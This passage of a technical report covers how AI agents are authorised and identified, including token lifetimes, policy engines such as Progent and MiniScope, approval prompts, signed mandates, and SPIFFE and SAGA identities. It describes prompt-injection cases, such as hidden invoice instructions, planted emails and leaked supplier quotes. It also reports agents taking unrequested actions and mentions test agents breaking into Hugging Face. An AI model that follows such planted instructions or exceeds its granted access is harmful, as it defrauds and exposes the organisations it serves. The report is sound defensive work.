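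Even crude rules improve on this. An agent that normally makes twenty requests a day could have a daily limit of thirty. That would hold a steered agent to 150 minutes of access, and the thirty-first request would trigger an alert. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend limiting how fast agents can act and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Neither measure would catch an attacker who wants only one false payment and is willing to wait until the agent is making few requests.

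Frequent requests also make an agent easier to stop. Once the authorisation server refuses them, the agent loses its access within five minutes, and nobody has to find and revoke old credentials. By contrast, although Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, customers who had connected Drift to other tools with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves in each tool.

Agents can also exceed their task without an attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a benchmark that measured how often coding agents took actions nobody had requested. It covered 500 scenarios across several products, with roughly 7,500 runs in all. When the researchers removed the prompt sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent.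 Rashidi notes that the agent had permission for all of these actions. A grant that expired at the end of the task would have allowed them too, because the agent took them while it was working, though a narrower grant might have blocked some.

### Two scenarios from the government guidance

In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors illustrate these problems with invented companies. In one scenario, an organisation uses an agent to handle purchasing approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid interruptions, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust whatever the purchasing agent does. An attacker then gains the agent's privileges by compromising a minor tool it uses. The attacker changes contracts and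 approves payments without setting off any alert, and the logs look normal because every action appears under a trusted identity.

Short-lived grants would offer limited protection in this case. The compromised tool is part of the agent's normal workflow, so it would be present each time a new grant arrived. The attacker would lose access overnight and regain it with the next morning's first task. A grant for a named payment or contract, checked against an order entered by somebody outside the agent, would help more. The attacker would then have to find or forge such an order before the agent could pay anyone.

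In the other scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information using a scheduling component from an outside supplier. The organisation does not review that component properly and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on permission decisions that it stored at start-up. This lets the attacker use sensitive account-management functions, then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

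Here a fresh decision for each request would make a real difference, provided it took the ticket into account. A ticket about a late delivery gives the agent no reason to change another customer's account details. If the decision considered only whether the agent was generally allowed to manage accounts, the answer would be the same every time and the attacker would still succeed.

The guidance doesn't specify a credential lifetime in minutes or hours. It advises organisations to replace permanent secrets with "ephemeral credentials that expire when the job is complete", and to withdraw any extra privileges as soon as a subtask ends. This makes sense because a sensible lifetime for paying an invoice would be too short for an overnight reconciliation of accounts. But somebody has to define when a job is complete, which can be difficult when an agent keeps finding more to do.

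The guidance calls for just-in-time credentials for "high-impact or privileged actions", and for agents to prove their identity again before every privileged call. It also calls for a central policy decision point to verify identity and authorisation for every request, privileged or not. An organisation could therefore let the purchasing agent keep a longer-lived credential for reading the product catalogue, as long as the decision point still checked each request made with it.

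### How a short grant turns into a long one

A company can set access tokens to expire after five minutes and still leave access open for months, usually because of a refresh token, which its holder can exchange for new access tokens. If a program stores a five-minute access token next to a refresh token that lasts ninety days, a thief who takes both may have access for ninety days. For this reason, Salesloft and Salesforce had to revoke Drift's refresh tokens along with its access tokens.

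An authorisation server can limit the risk from a stolen refresh token by issuing a new one at each exchange and cancelling the old one. If a thief and the real agent both hold the same token, one of them will eventually present it after the other has used it, and the server can then cancel the whole series. For a job as short as paying an invoice, it's simpler not to issue a refresh token. Overnight work is harder because the agent needs a way to continue after the person who started the task has gone home.

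Stored decisions cause a similar problem. Checking the rules takes time, so an enforcement point may store a recent decision to allow an agent and skip the next check. Suppose the token for the £4,200 invoice expires at 10:10, and the gateway in front of the payment system checks it at 10:09. If the gateway stores that decision for an hour, the agent can keep getting through until 11:09. A stored decision should therefore expire no later than its token and cover only the request it was made for. The support agent in the government scenario had no such limit on what it stored. NHIMG also mentions services that don't check a token's expiry on every request, where the stated lifetime gives false confidence.

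When the payment system verifies signed tokens by itself, a revoked token keeps working until it expires. A five-minute token revoked at a random point in its life works for another two and a half minutes on average, enough for 1,500 calls at ten a second. An eight-hour token works for another four hours on average, enough for 144,000 calls. The token's lifetime sets the longest possible delay, which is the best argument for short lifetimes in systems that cannot check every request with the authorisation server.

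Even a short-lived token can remain valid after the subtask that needed it has ended. If the purchasing agent pays the invoice in forty seconds, a ten-minute token leaves it with more than nine minutes of unnecessary authority. In that time the agent may read several more documents, any of which could contain a hidden instruction. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that deals with this "lingering authority" by withdrawing each token as soon as its subtask finishes, even if the token's time limit hasn't passed.

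A well-timed permission can still rest on facts that have changed since it was granted. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose the policy decision point approves a payment to the supplier's account on file at 10:02, and at 10:03 a fraudster changes the account number in the company's register. If the payment system looks up the number at 10:04, it sends the money to the fraudster under a valid grant. Shortening the grant would only give the fraudster less time to make the change, but writing the account number into the grant would prevent this particular fraud.

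Agents are prone to this problem because they often read something, think about it, and act some time later. Rashidi cites a test with 66 tasks in which three defences together modestly reduced the share of agents' runs containing such a flaw, from 12 to 8 per cent. In follow-up work on ten open-source agents that use web browsers, researchers found the same weakness was common, since a web page can change after an agent plans a click but before it makes it.

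Authorisation also controls only the access routes that pass through it. Agents that OpenAI was testing showed this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Delay, load and dependence

The added delay depends on whether the system checks each grant or each call. If issuing a grant takes a fifth of a second, twenty grants a day delay the purchasing agent by four seconds, which nobody would notice. Checking every call adds more delay. Suppose an agent makes calls one after another, each taking a tenth of a second, and a policy check adds a twentieth of a second to each. A job of 3,000 calls then takes seven and a half minutes instead of five. It also outlasts a five-minute token, so the agent has to stop partway through and request another.

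The load on the authorisation service differs even more. A thousand agents that each need twenty grants a day produce 20,000 requests a day, which one modest server could handle. If the same agents each make ten calls a second and the service has to approve every call, it must make 10,000 decisions a second. NHIMG notes that the overhead is especially noticeable where several agents need short-lived access to the same data. Engineers under pressure to speed up the system tend to reuse stored decisions and issue longer-lived tokens, which bring back the exposure that short grants were supposed to remove.

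Dependence on the authorisation server is probably the most serious drawback. If it fails, agents with five-minute tokens stop working within five minutes, while agents with eight-hour tokens may keep working until the evening. A server that is available 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. The purchasing agent might mark an invoice as approved just before a failure and then be unable to pay it.

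The aftermath of the Drift breach shows some of what a sudden loss of access does to a business. As a precaution, Salesforce also cut off Salesloft's other software, although investigators had found no malicious activity in those connections. Salesloft's customers could no longer import records from Salesforce, record their sales activity there or use their forecasting pages. When the connection came back, Salesloft's staff had to help each customer reconcile the two sets of data before turning synchronisation on again. Drift itself was offline from 5 to 16 September.

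A company has to decide in advance what happens when its authorisation service does not respond. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors prefer systems that fail safely, with agents stopping and referring uncertain cases to a person. That is clearly right for a purchasing agent, because most purchases can wait a few hours, but less obviously right for an agent that blocks attacks on a hospital's network. Companies with such systems often keep an emergency credential that works when the authorisation service is down. This credential therefore has to be a standing permission, and a thief who finds it will not need a five-minute token.

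## Who decides whether to grant a request, and how well?

The decision to allow the £4,200 payment could come from a rule an administrator wrote last year, a rule a language model wrote this morning from the clerk's request, a program that predicts what the clerk would say, or the clerk herself, through a prompt on her screen. A company can combine these, for instance by using a rule for small payments and asking the clerk about large ones.

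Many agents have no check on each request. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common software frameworks for building agents, found that these frameworks restrict which tools an agent can reach but by default do not authorise each call. Under that default, a purchasing agent with a payment tool can use it to pay anyone.

### Rules that people write in advance

A fixed rule might allow payments below £5,000 to any supplier in the company's register. It uses only the facts its author chose, here the amount and the payee, so instructions hidden in an invoice in white text do not change the result. It depends on the author's judgement and the accuracy of the register, and it usually goes wrong in situations the author did not foresee.

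Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, tested two fixed rules on an agent doing 20 office tasks with files and email, such as backing up important documents. With no rules, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks. A rule against changing anything reduced this to zero, because every task involved writing something. A rule that allowed everything except deletion lowered the average to 12.2, but let the agent forward emails about security problems when a planted message told it to.

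Users, rather than an administrator, can write the rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants set standing rules for an assistant before it worked through a simulated day of 18 actions. Users know their own affairs, though they may know little about how agents fail.

Spending limits are the most familiar rule of this kind, but they are rather weak. *Beyond OAuth* points out that when a user asks an agent to pay $100, a $500 limit does not give the agent permission to pay $499. The limit caps the loss but does not identify the payment the user wanted.

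### Rules that a model writes for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write new rules for each task. The model receives the user's request, the documentation for the agent's tools and "trusted context", meaning information that the developer believes an attacker cannot change. In the prototype, this included usernames, email addresses, the date and file names, but not email contents. For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary code then enforces the rules, so a hidden instruction that misleads the agent cannot change them.

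For a request to answer urgent work emails, for example, the model allowed messages only from the user, to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line, and prohibited all deletion.

With Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about the same as under the rule that allowed everything except deletion. It failed some tasks because Conseca's rules blocked convenient but not strictly necessary steps, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary in it, and the fairly basic agent could not find another way. The security test used one planted email that told the agent to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever her urgent emails requested. A test with one planted email cannot show how often attacks would succeed.

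That exception shows how much Conseca relies on the user's request to contain the relevant facts. If the clerk writes "pay the attached invoice", the model writing the rules cannot see the amount or the account number, since both are in a document from outside. It has to block the payment or leave the amount and account unrestricted. Trusting more context would help, but it is easy to include context that outsiders control. For instance, a company that saves suppliers' attachments under their original names lets outsiders choose some of the file names that Conseca's prototype trusts.

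*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change as the agent learns more. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do whatever is in Alice's weekly to-do email. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. It contains a request for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so a model proposes rules for reading emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, but this fails because no rule allows the agent to send email.

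A hidden instruction might also mislead the model that updates the rules. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one using a solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold at once. The new policy takes effect automatically only if the old one already allowed every tool call it allows. Any other change needs approval. For example, restricting Slack messages to one name passes automatically, but adding permission to send email does not. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions cannot grow without approval.

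On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hidden instructions in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks. In both tests, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ran the agent and wrote the rules.

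In these main tests, Progent approved every proposed increase automatically, to represent a careless user. Monotonic confinement gives no protection in that setting, so the results mostly measure how well the model writes rules. Most of the improvement came from the model's first policy. When the researchers kept that policy fixed throughout each AgentDojo task, attacks succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, and the later updates lowered that rate by only 1.5 percentage points. The first policy probably works so well because the model writes it before seeing any text from outside.

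Shi and colleagues also report that manual approval reduced successful attacks to zero. However, they assumed a user with strong security awareness who would reject a malicious address and refuse unrestricted access to a tool that sends money. They did not test this with ordinary users, so the result shows only what a very careful reviewer could achieve. Only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval, which is encouraging because reviewers are more likely to stay careful when they are interrupted less often.

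*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when writing policies by hand and hostile tool results could cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver addresses the second problem only if whoever approves increases in permissions can recognise a bad one. Three kinds of attack on the update process raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. But Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

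### The smallest permission for a plan

An agent that chooses its own access often takes more than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates which set of OAuth scopes covers the agent's plan with the lowest total penalty, where a scope's penalty rises with the number of operations it allows. The researchers tested whether language models could choose scopes equally well, using model-written requests for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. Commercial models such as GPT-5 matched the calculated answer in 70 to 83 per cent of cases, and open models in only 20 to 34 per cent. On tasks that involved several services, the scopes chosen by GPT-5 allowed 12 per cent more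 operations than necessary, and those chosen by one open model allowed more than twice as many. The comparison assumes that this penalty is the right measure, but a model is clearly a poor substitute for a calculation that adds only 1 to 6 per cent to the running time.

By the same calculation, six of the connections that ChatGPT and Claude offer to other services had excess permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, requested permissions covering 50 operations when its advertised features needed only 32. The extra permissions let it change and delete emails, although the interface described it as read-only.

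MiniScope treats the user as trusted and the agent's plan as untrusted. If a hidden instruction adds "delete this email" to the plan, MiniScope finds the smallest permission that includes deletion and asks the user to grant it. If she had asked the agent to reply to an email, she has to notice that the task shouldn't need that permission. If she has already allowed the agent to send email, it can send a message to the wrong person without prompting her, because the permission does not specify recipients.

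Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use to see how often people would have to answer such prompts. Between 18 and 60 per cent of requests led to a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. For one of these users, asking about each operation separately would have produced about four times as many prompts. The evaluation measured permissions, delay and user effort, but not how many attacks MiniScope stops. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least-privilege systems should measure false denials and the burden on users as well as attacks. The evaluations of Conseca, Progent and MiniScope each cover some of these measures, but none involved real users.

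### Predicting what the user would allow

A company could reduce the number of prompts by predicting users' answers. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data, participants chose to share it always, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task did not need.

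The researchers then built a predictor from two programs. A language model used each person's earlier choices and answers about privacy, and a second program searched for people with similar choices. Together they predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly. When someone had refused to share data, the predictor wrongly granted access 15.2 per cent of the time. When it answered only the 25.9 per cent of cases in which it was most confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but the user would have to decide the other three-quarters.

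These figures look less impressive beside those for a program that grants every request, which would have been right 69.3 per cent of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data were grants. Without any record of a person's past choices, the predictor was right only 66.9 per cent of the time, though unlike that program it refused some requests. A record of one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7 per cent. The data also contains only "always" and "never" answers, so it omits the cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again, which are presumably harder to predict.

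A predictor can be right about what people would allow and still make bad decisions, because it learns from people who share too much. No participant in the study gave appropriate permissions throughout. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78 per cent of the time, and a predictor that copied them perfectly would do the same. The study also concerned sharing data, and a clerk's willingness to share an address is weak evidence of whether she would pay a particular invoice.

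### What people do with permission prompts

The clerk knows what she wanted, but whether it is safe to ask her depends on how people respond to prompts. The best figures on this come from coding agents. By default, Claude Code used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. In March, the technology blog Flowhat (2026) reported Anthropic's figure that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

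A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of all commands. Judging reviewers requires showing them dangerous commands and counting how many they stop. Hyrax, a software site, describes such a test, using data Anthropic published with the change. People blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, a program that judges each action without asking the user, blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The gap is very large, although the figures do not measure how often the classifier stopped harmless work, and Anthropic sells the product.

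The test also measured approval fatigue, people's tendency to pay less attention as prompts pile up. Reviewers blocked roughly 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Even fresh reviewers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so eliminating fatigue would not make human approval reliable.

One likely reason is that people can't tell what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic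 approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. Some reports involved both problems. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often approval works.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. According to the study, agents are built to look for another route after a refusal, so saying no can lead straight to another prompt.

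Fewer prompts might help if the remaining ones are worth reading. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. People evidently read plans more closely, although they may often reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous. This suggests that the purchasing agent should ask the clerk to approve a payment if the supplier's bank details have changed, and that rules should handle routine payments.

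*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested some of these ideas with simulated approvers. An attacker who could send unlimited prompts always got an approval eventually. Limits on the number of prompts, including a lockout after several refusals, reduced the attacker's success rate to between 45 and 60 per cent, which is far too high for payments. On harmless tasks, the system asked for approval an average of 0.75 times per task. The paper also compared policies for deciding when to ask, but their ranking depended on how quickly people were assumed to tire, so only experiments with people can settle which policy is best.

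### Approvals for one exact action

Suppose the clerk does read the prompt and approves a payment of £4,200. An ordinary "yes" isn't firmly tied to the payment's details, so a compromised agent could change the account number after she clicks. The approval therefore has to cover the exact operation.

A passkey can provide this. It is a cryptographic key on a phone or laptop that signs a message after its owner uses a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. When someone logs in to a website, the passkey normally signs a random value, which proves that they hold the device but not that they approved any payment. For an approval, the payment system can instead derive that value from the payment's details, including the amount and account number. If the agent changes either later, the signature no longer matches. Software outside the agent's control must also display the payment, because otherwise the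 agent could show the clerk £4,200 while her device signs for £40,000.

SUDP's custodian checks a signed approval, which Zhou and Zhang note covers a standardised description of the operation. The description must be standardised because changing a single character changes the hash completely. If the clerk's phone writes "£4,200" and the custodian writes "4200.00 GBP", the hashes differ and the custodian refuses a valid payment. Both therefore have to write the operation in the same form, leaving no details for the agent to fill in later.

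Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, applies signed approvals to shopping. It uses the term "mandate" for a signed record of what a user has authorised. When the user is present, the agent assembles a shopping cart and the merchant signs it to guarantee the goods and the price. The user then checks the cart on her device and signs a cart mandate. If the agent changes the cart after that, the signatures no longer match. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

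Purchases made while the user is away are harder, because no cart exists when she signs. A typical case is an agent that buys concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The user signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry time, and the agent may buy without asking her again once the conditions are met. The mandate proves that she agreed to those conditions, but she never saw the purchase. If she authorises two tickets at up to £80 each, the agent can buy two seats behind a pillar and still comply with the mandate. Tighter conditions would prevent this, but more purchases would fail.

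A signature also can't show that the person understood what she signed. The clerk may sign for a payment to a fraudster's account because she can't tell from the number whose account it is. The fatigue figures for coding agents probably apply to fingerprint prompts too, though a fingerprint takes slightly more effort than a click.

### Permitted steps with a wrong purpose

Suppose the purchasing agent may read suppliers' quotes to compare prices, and may email suppliers to negotiate. Supplier A hides an instruction in its quote, and the agent follows it by emailing A the price that supplier B has offered. Every call is within the agent's permissions, so a rule that checks one call at a time would allow them all. MiniScope's smallest set of scopes would include both permissions. Progent could block the email if its rules excluded A as a recipient, but the agent is supposed to negotiate with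 A.

The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do more than anyone had asked. No attacker was involved, and the agents stayed inside the workspace they were allowed to use.

Checks that track earlier actions can catch some of these cases. A company that requires extra approval above £5,000 could add up each week's payments to each supplier, so that an agent could not avoid the approval by splitting a £9,800 bill into two payments of £4,900. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations. Such a system works only if somebody has anticipated the combination and the monitor covers every step.

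People can look for bad combinations too, if the approval screen shows them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions in chronological order, while the other linked them to their combined consequence. For the leaked quote, the linked version might show the clerk that an email to A would disclose a price from B, which is much easier to judge than a list of recent file accesses.

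Another proposal is to make the agent declare its purpose, such as "pay supplier for March delivery", and to authorise only actions that fit it. This does little against an attacker who can steer the agent, because the agent writes both the declaration and the payment request. An agent that follows instructions hidden in white type in an invoice can attach the same declaration to a fraudulent payment.

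A declaration is more useful when it points the authorisation server to a record the agent could not have written, such as the clerk's open task, though the server then bases its decision mainly on that record. An investigator can also use the declaration later to compare the stated purpose with what happened.

The purpose could come from the user instead. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent has read any project files or tool results. When the agent passes part of the work to another agent, it proposes how much authority to pass on, within that limit. The strong results of Progent's first policy support this approach. AP2's intent mandate draws on both the agent and the user, since in the 2025 version the shopping agent writes the description of what the user wants and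 the user confirms it. The protection comes from the user's confirmation, which has all the weaknesses of human approval.

Even a purpose stated directly by the user can contain an attacker's words. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. If a clerk pastes a whole invoice into her request, including an instruction that an attacker hid in white type, that instruction becomes part of the text from which the system derives its limits. Her request may also be vague. "Sort out the supplier invoices" could reasonably mean paying, disputing or filing them.

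The leaked quote shows why stating the purpose more precisely may not be enough. "Negotiate a lower price with supplier A" fits both an honest negotiation and one in which the agent reveals supplier B's offer to put pressure on A. To tell them apart, the company needs a rule about where information may go, such as one that bars text from one supplier's quote from appearing in an email to another. Zhou and Zhang discuss systems that enforce such rules by labelling data and tracking it through the agent's work. This could stop the leak however the agent describes its purpose, provided the label stays attached when the agent paraphrases the quote.

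## What makes an agent's identity verifiable?

A rule that lets the purchasing agent pay suppliers works only if the payment system can verify that a request comes from the purchasing agent. But "the purchasing agent" could mean the language model, the agent the IT department built around that model, one running copy of that agent, or the session in which a clerk asked it to pay an invoice.

### Which agent, exactly?

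Suppose six copies of the agent are working for six clerks, and an instruction hidden in an invoice misleads one copy. Blocking the model would stop every agent in the company that uses it, perhaps including the one that answers customers' emails. Blocking the configured agent, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools and permissions, would also stop the five copies that are paying genuine invoices. Shutting down only the misled copy would not be enough if the software saves each session and reloads it after a crash, because the hidden instruction would be reloaded too, so the company needs to identify the session.

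Other faults need other identifiers. If the IT department wrote a careless instruction into the configuration, ending one session doesn't fix the problem, because every new session starts with the same instruction. If an update made the model worse at copying account numbers, every agent built on that model has the fault, and the name "purchasing agent" doesn't show which agents use that model.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, made an early case for identifying the session, which they call an instance and define by its first user and the text the model is working from. They suggest a two-part identifier, `system_identifier:instance_identifier`, so that an investigator can tell which product and session were involved. They also propose tentative rules for awkward cases. A reloaded session keeps its identifier, because its history still affects how it behaves. If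 a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own identifier and a link to the original. The system part changes if the underlying model is replaced or fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a customer's data.

Most existing identifiers are coarser than this. An API token usually identifies a user or device to one service, and a user account covers everything a person's agents do there.

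An identity should last as long as the agent it names. The configured purchasing agent may work for the company for years, and auditors need to follow it under one name. It might also start a helper that reads one contract and stops after twenty seconds. The helper's identity should end then, because any later request under that name would come from a thief or a fault. The company should never reuse the identifier, and it has to keep the records long after the identity ends, since somebody may dispute the contract two years later.

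SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a submission to NIST from a company that sells digital credentials, recommends pairing just-in-time permissions with a long-lived identity for each agent. That suits configured agents, but a helper that runs for twenty seconds doesn't need a long-lived identity. An agent can also keep the same name for years while replacing the keys that prove its identity every hour.

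### From a running program to a signed name

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for giving identities to running programs. SPIRE is software that implements it. A company that used them for the purchasing agent would go through these steps:

1. An administrator records which program should get which name. The entry might specify the agent's account on the company's servers and a fingerprint of its program files.
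2. The agent starts and asks a local SPIRE component for an identity. The component asks the operating system which program made the request and compares the answer with the administrator's entry. This is the attestation step, which replaces a stored password.
3. If the two match, the company's SPIRE server signs a short document that contains the agent's name, its public key and an expiry time, often about an hour away. The agent keeps the matching private key.
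4. The agent connects to the payment system and signs data that includes a fresh random value from it. The payment system checks that signature against the public key in the document. It also checks the document's own signature against the issuer's public key, which it already holds.

As with a key-bound token, a copy of the document is useless without the private key. A recording of an earlier connection doesn't help a thief either, because the random value is new each time.

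The identity checks are only as strict as the administrator's entry. If that entry covers any program running under the finance department's account, a developer's test script running under that account gets the purchasing agent's name and passes every later check. The six copies of the agent normally share a name because they all match the same entry. SPIFFE used this way identifies the configured agent, so the company has to add something, such as a session number in each request, to tell the copies and sessions apart.

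### Who issues an identity, and who can check it

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, reviews several identity systems, including SPIFFE. They differ mainly in how widely an identity can be verified outside the organisation that issued it.

| System | Who issues the identity | Who can check it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE workload identity | The organisation that controls the agent's servers | That organisation's systems, and partners that have agreed to accept its issuer | The issuer stops renewing it and the last document expires |
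| OAuth client identity | The authorisation server where the agent's software registers | That server and the services that rely on it | The server deletes the registration |
| Verifiable credential with a decentralised identifier | The holder creates the identifier; a bank, employer or other issuer signs the credential | Anyone who can find the issuer's public key and trusts the issuer | The issuer marks the credential as revoked on a published list |
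| Web Bot Auth | The agent's operator, which publishes its own public key | Any website that supports the scheme | The operator withdraws the key, or the website blocks the operator |

A supplier's sales system cannot inspect the purchasing company's servers, so the supplier has little reason to trust a SPIFFE document about what runs on them. South regards this as a significant problem for agents that work across organisations. Two companies can agree in advance to trust each other's issuers, which is realistic for a major supplier but not for a website the agent has just found.

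An OAuth client identity names the software that connects to a service, such as a desktop chat program, but many different agents may run inside that program. The identity can also be nearly meaningless. The Model Context Protocol initially relied on dynamic registration, which lets any program register itself with a server and immediately receive an identity. South warns that this fills servers with anonymous clients that nobody can trace to a developer. One alternative uses a web address as the client's identity, and the server fetches a description of the software from that address. This at least shows that whoever controls the address published the description.

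A verifiable credential is a signed set of statements about its holder, such as "this agent belongs to a company registered in England". A decentralised identifier is a name linked to a public key, which the holder can use with many services without relying on any of them to provide it. The identifier lets a supplier recognise an agent it has dealt with before, and the credential adds statements signed by someone else. A stranger learns very little from an identifier alone, because anyone can create thousands of them. SpruceID wants agents to carry such credentials in a digital wallet, with a chain of authority that leads back to a responsible person or organisation. SpruceID has a commercial interest in this because it sells the wallets, but a supplier does need something of the kind before it deals with an unfamiliar agent.

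Some agents already use decentralised identifiers on the network behind Bluesky, a social media service. *Re* (astral100, 2026), another comment to NIST, counts more than 40 of them and lists one, Astral, as its primary author. It describes a disclosure scheme in which an agent publishes a record naming its operator, and the operator publishes a matching record. Other people should believe the link only if both records exist, and either party can end it by deleting its own. This stops a fraudster's agent from claiming the purchasing company as its operator, but it doesn't establish who controls the operator's account. The comment also objects that NIST's first project excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. That complaint is fair, since those agents are the hardest to identify.

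Web Bot Auth is for agents that browse public websites. The agent signs parts of each web request, and the website checks the signature against a key that the agent's operator has published. A site that blocks automated visitors can then admit a known operator's agents, whatever internet address they come from. South notes that the scheme authenticates the platform behind the agent. The website would know which company's browsing service a request came from, but not necessarily which customer sent the agent.

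The purchasing agent might reasonably use all four systems: a SPIFFE identity for the company's payment system, an OAuth client identity for its email provider, a credential for a new supplier and signed requests for browsing catalogues. Only the company's records would then show that the four belong to one agent. South fears that proprietary products, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, will add more identities that do not work together.

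### Identifiers meant for strangers

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed an ID that any outsider dealing with an agent could read. Besides the identifier, it would contain or link to facts about the agent. They suggest including its system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of known incidents, and the IDs of any agents that it started or that started it.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the last item with a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent starts several other agents, possibly through different AI companies, and each gives its ID to the telephone company. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. They concede that the police could probably have traced the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time in this case.

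An outsider can rely on an ID only if nobody altered it in transit, its stated author created it, and it belongs to the session that presents it. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and a digital signature shows who created the ID. An attacker could still copy a genuine ID and attach it to another agent, so the ID must also be bound to each message that the real agent sends. The outsider must also trust the author. Chan and colleagues don't address that trust, which is a significant omission because a fraudster can also produce a validly signed ID.

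One recommendation is to run limited trials of agent IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. Services could restrict how fast agents without IDs make requests, but should still admit them.

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built *SAGA*, a working system for agents that contact one another. A central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and their agents. Each user first proves to an outside identity service that they are human, then creates keys for an agent and signs a record of its name, device, network address and public keys. Other agents can use this record to check which user vouches for the agent.

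Users also decide who may contact their agents. For example, a policy might allow contact from the calendar agent of anyone at a named company, with up to ten one-time keys per agent. When an agent (the caller) makes contact, the Provider gives it one of these keys, a public value g<sup>s</sup> whose secret s only the receiving agent knows. The caller has its own long-term secret a and public value g<sup>a</sup>. The caller computes (g<sup>s</sup>)<sup>a</sup> and the receiver computes (g<sup>a</sup>)<sup>s</sup>. Both get the same number, which nobody else can feasibly work out from the public values. The receiver uses that number to encrypt an access token that has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The token also contains the caller's public key, so the receiver can refuse it if a different agent presents it.

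SAGA blocked seven of the eight attacks tested, including attempts to use another agent's token and to register copies of an agent. In the eighth, the attacker had a valid token and got through until it expired. With two agents and the Provider on three continents, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each test task, or less than 0.6 per cent of the total time, so delay is evidently not the obstacle.

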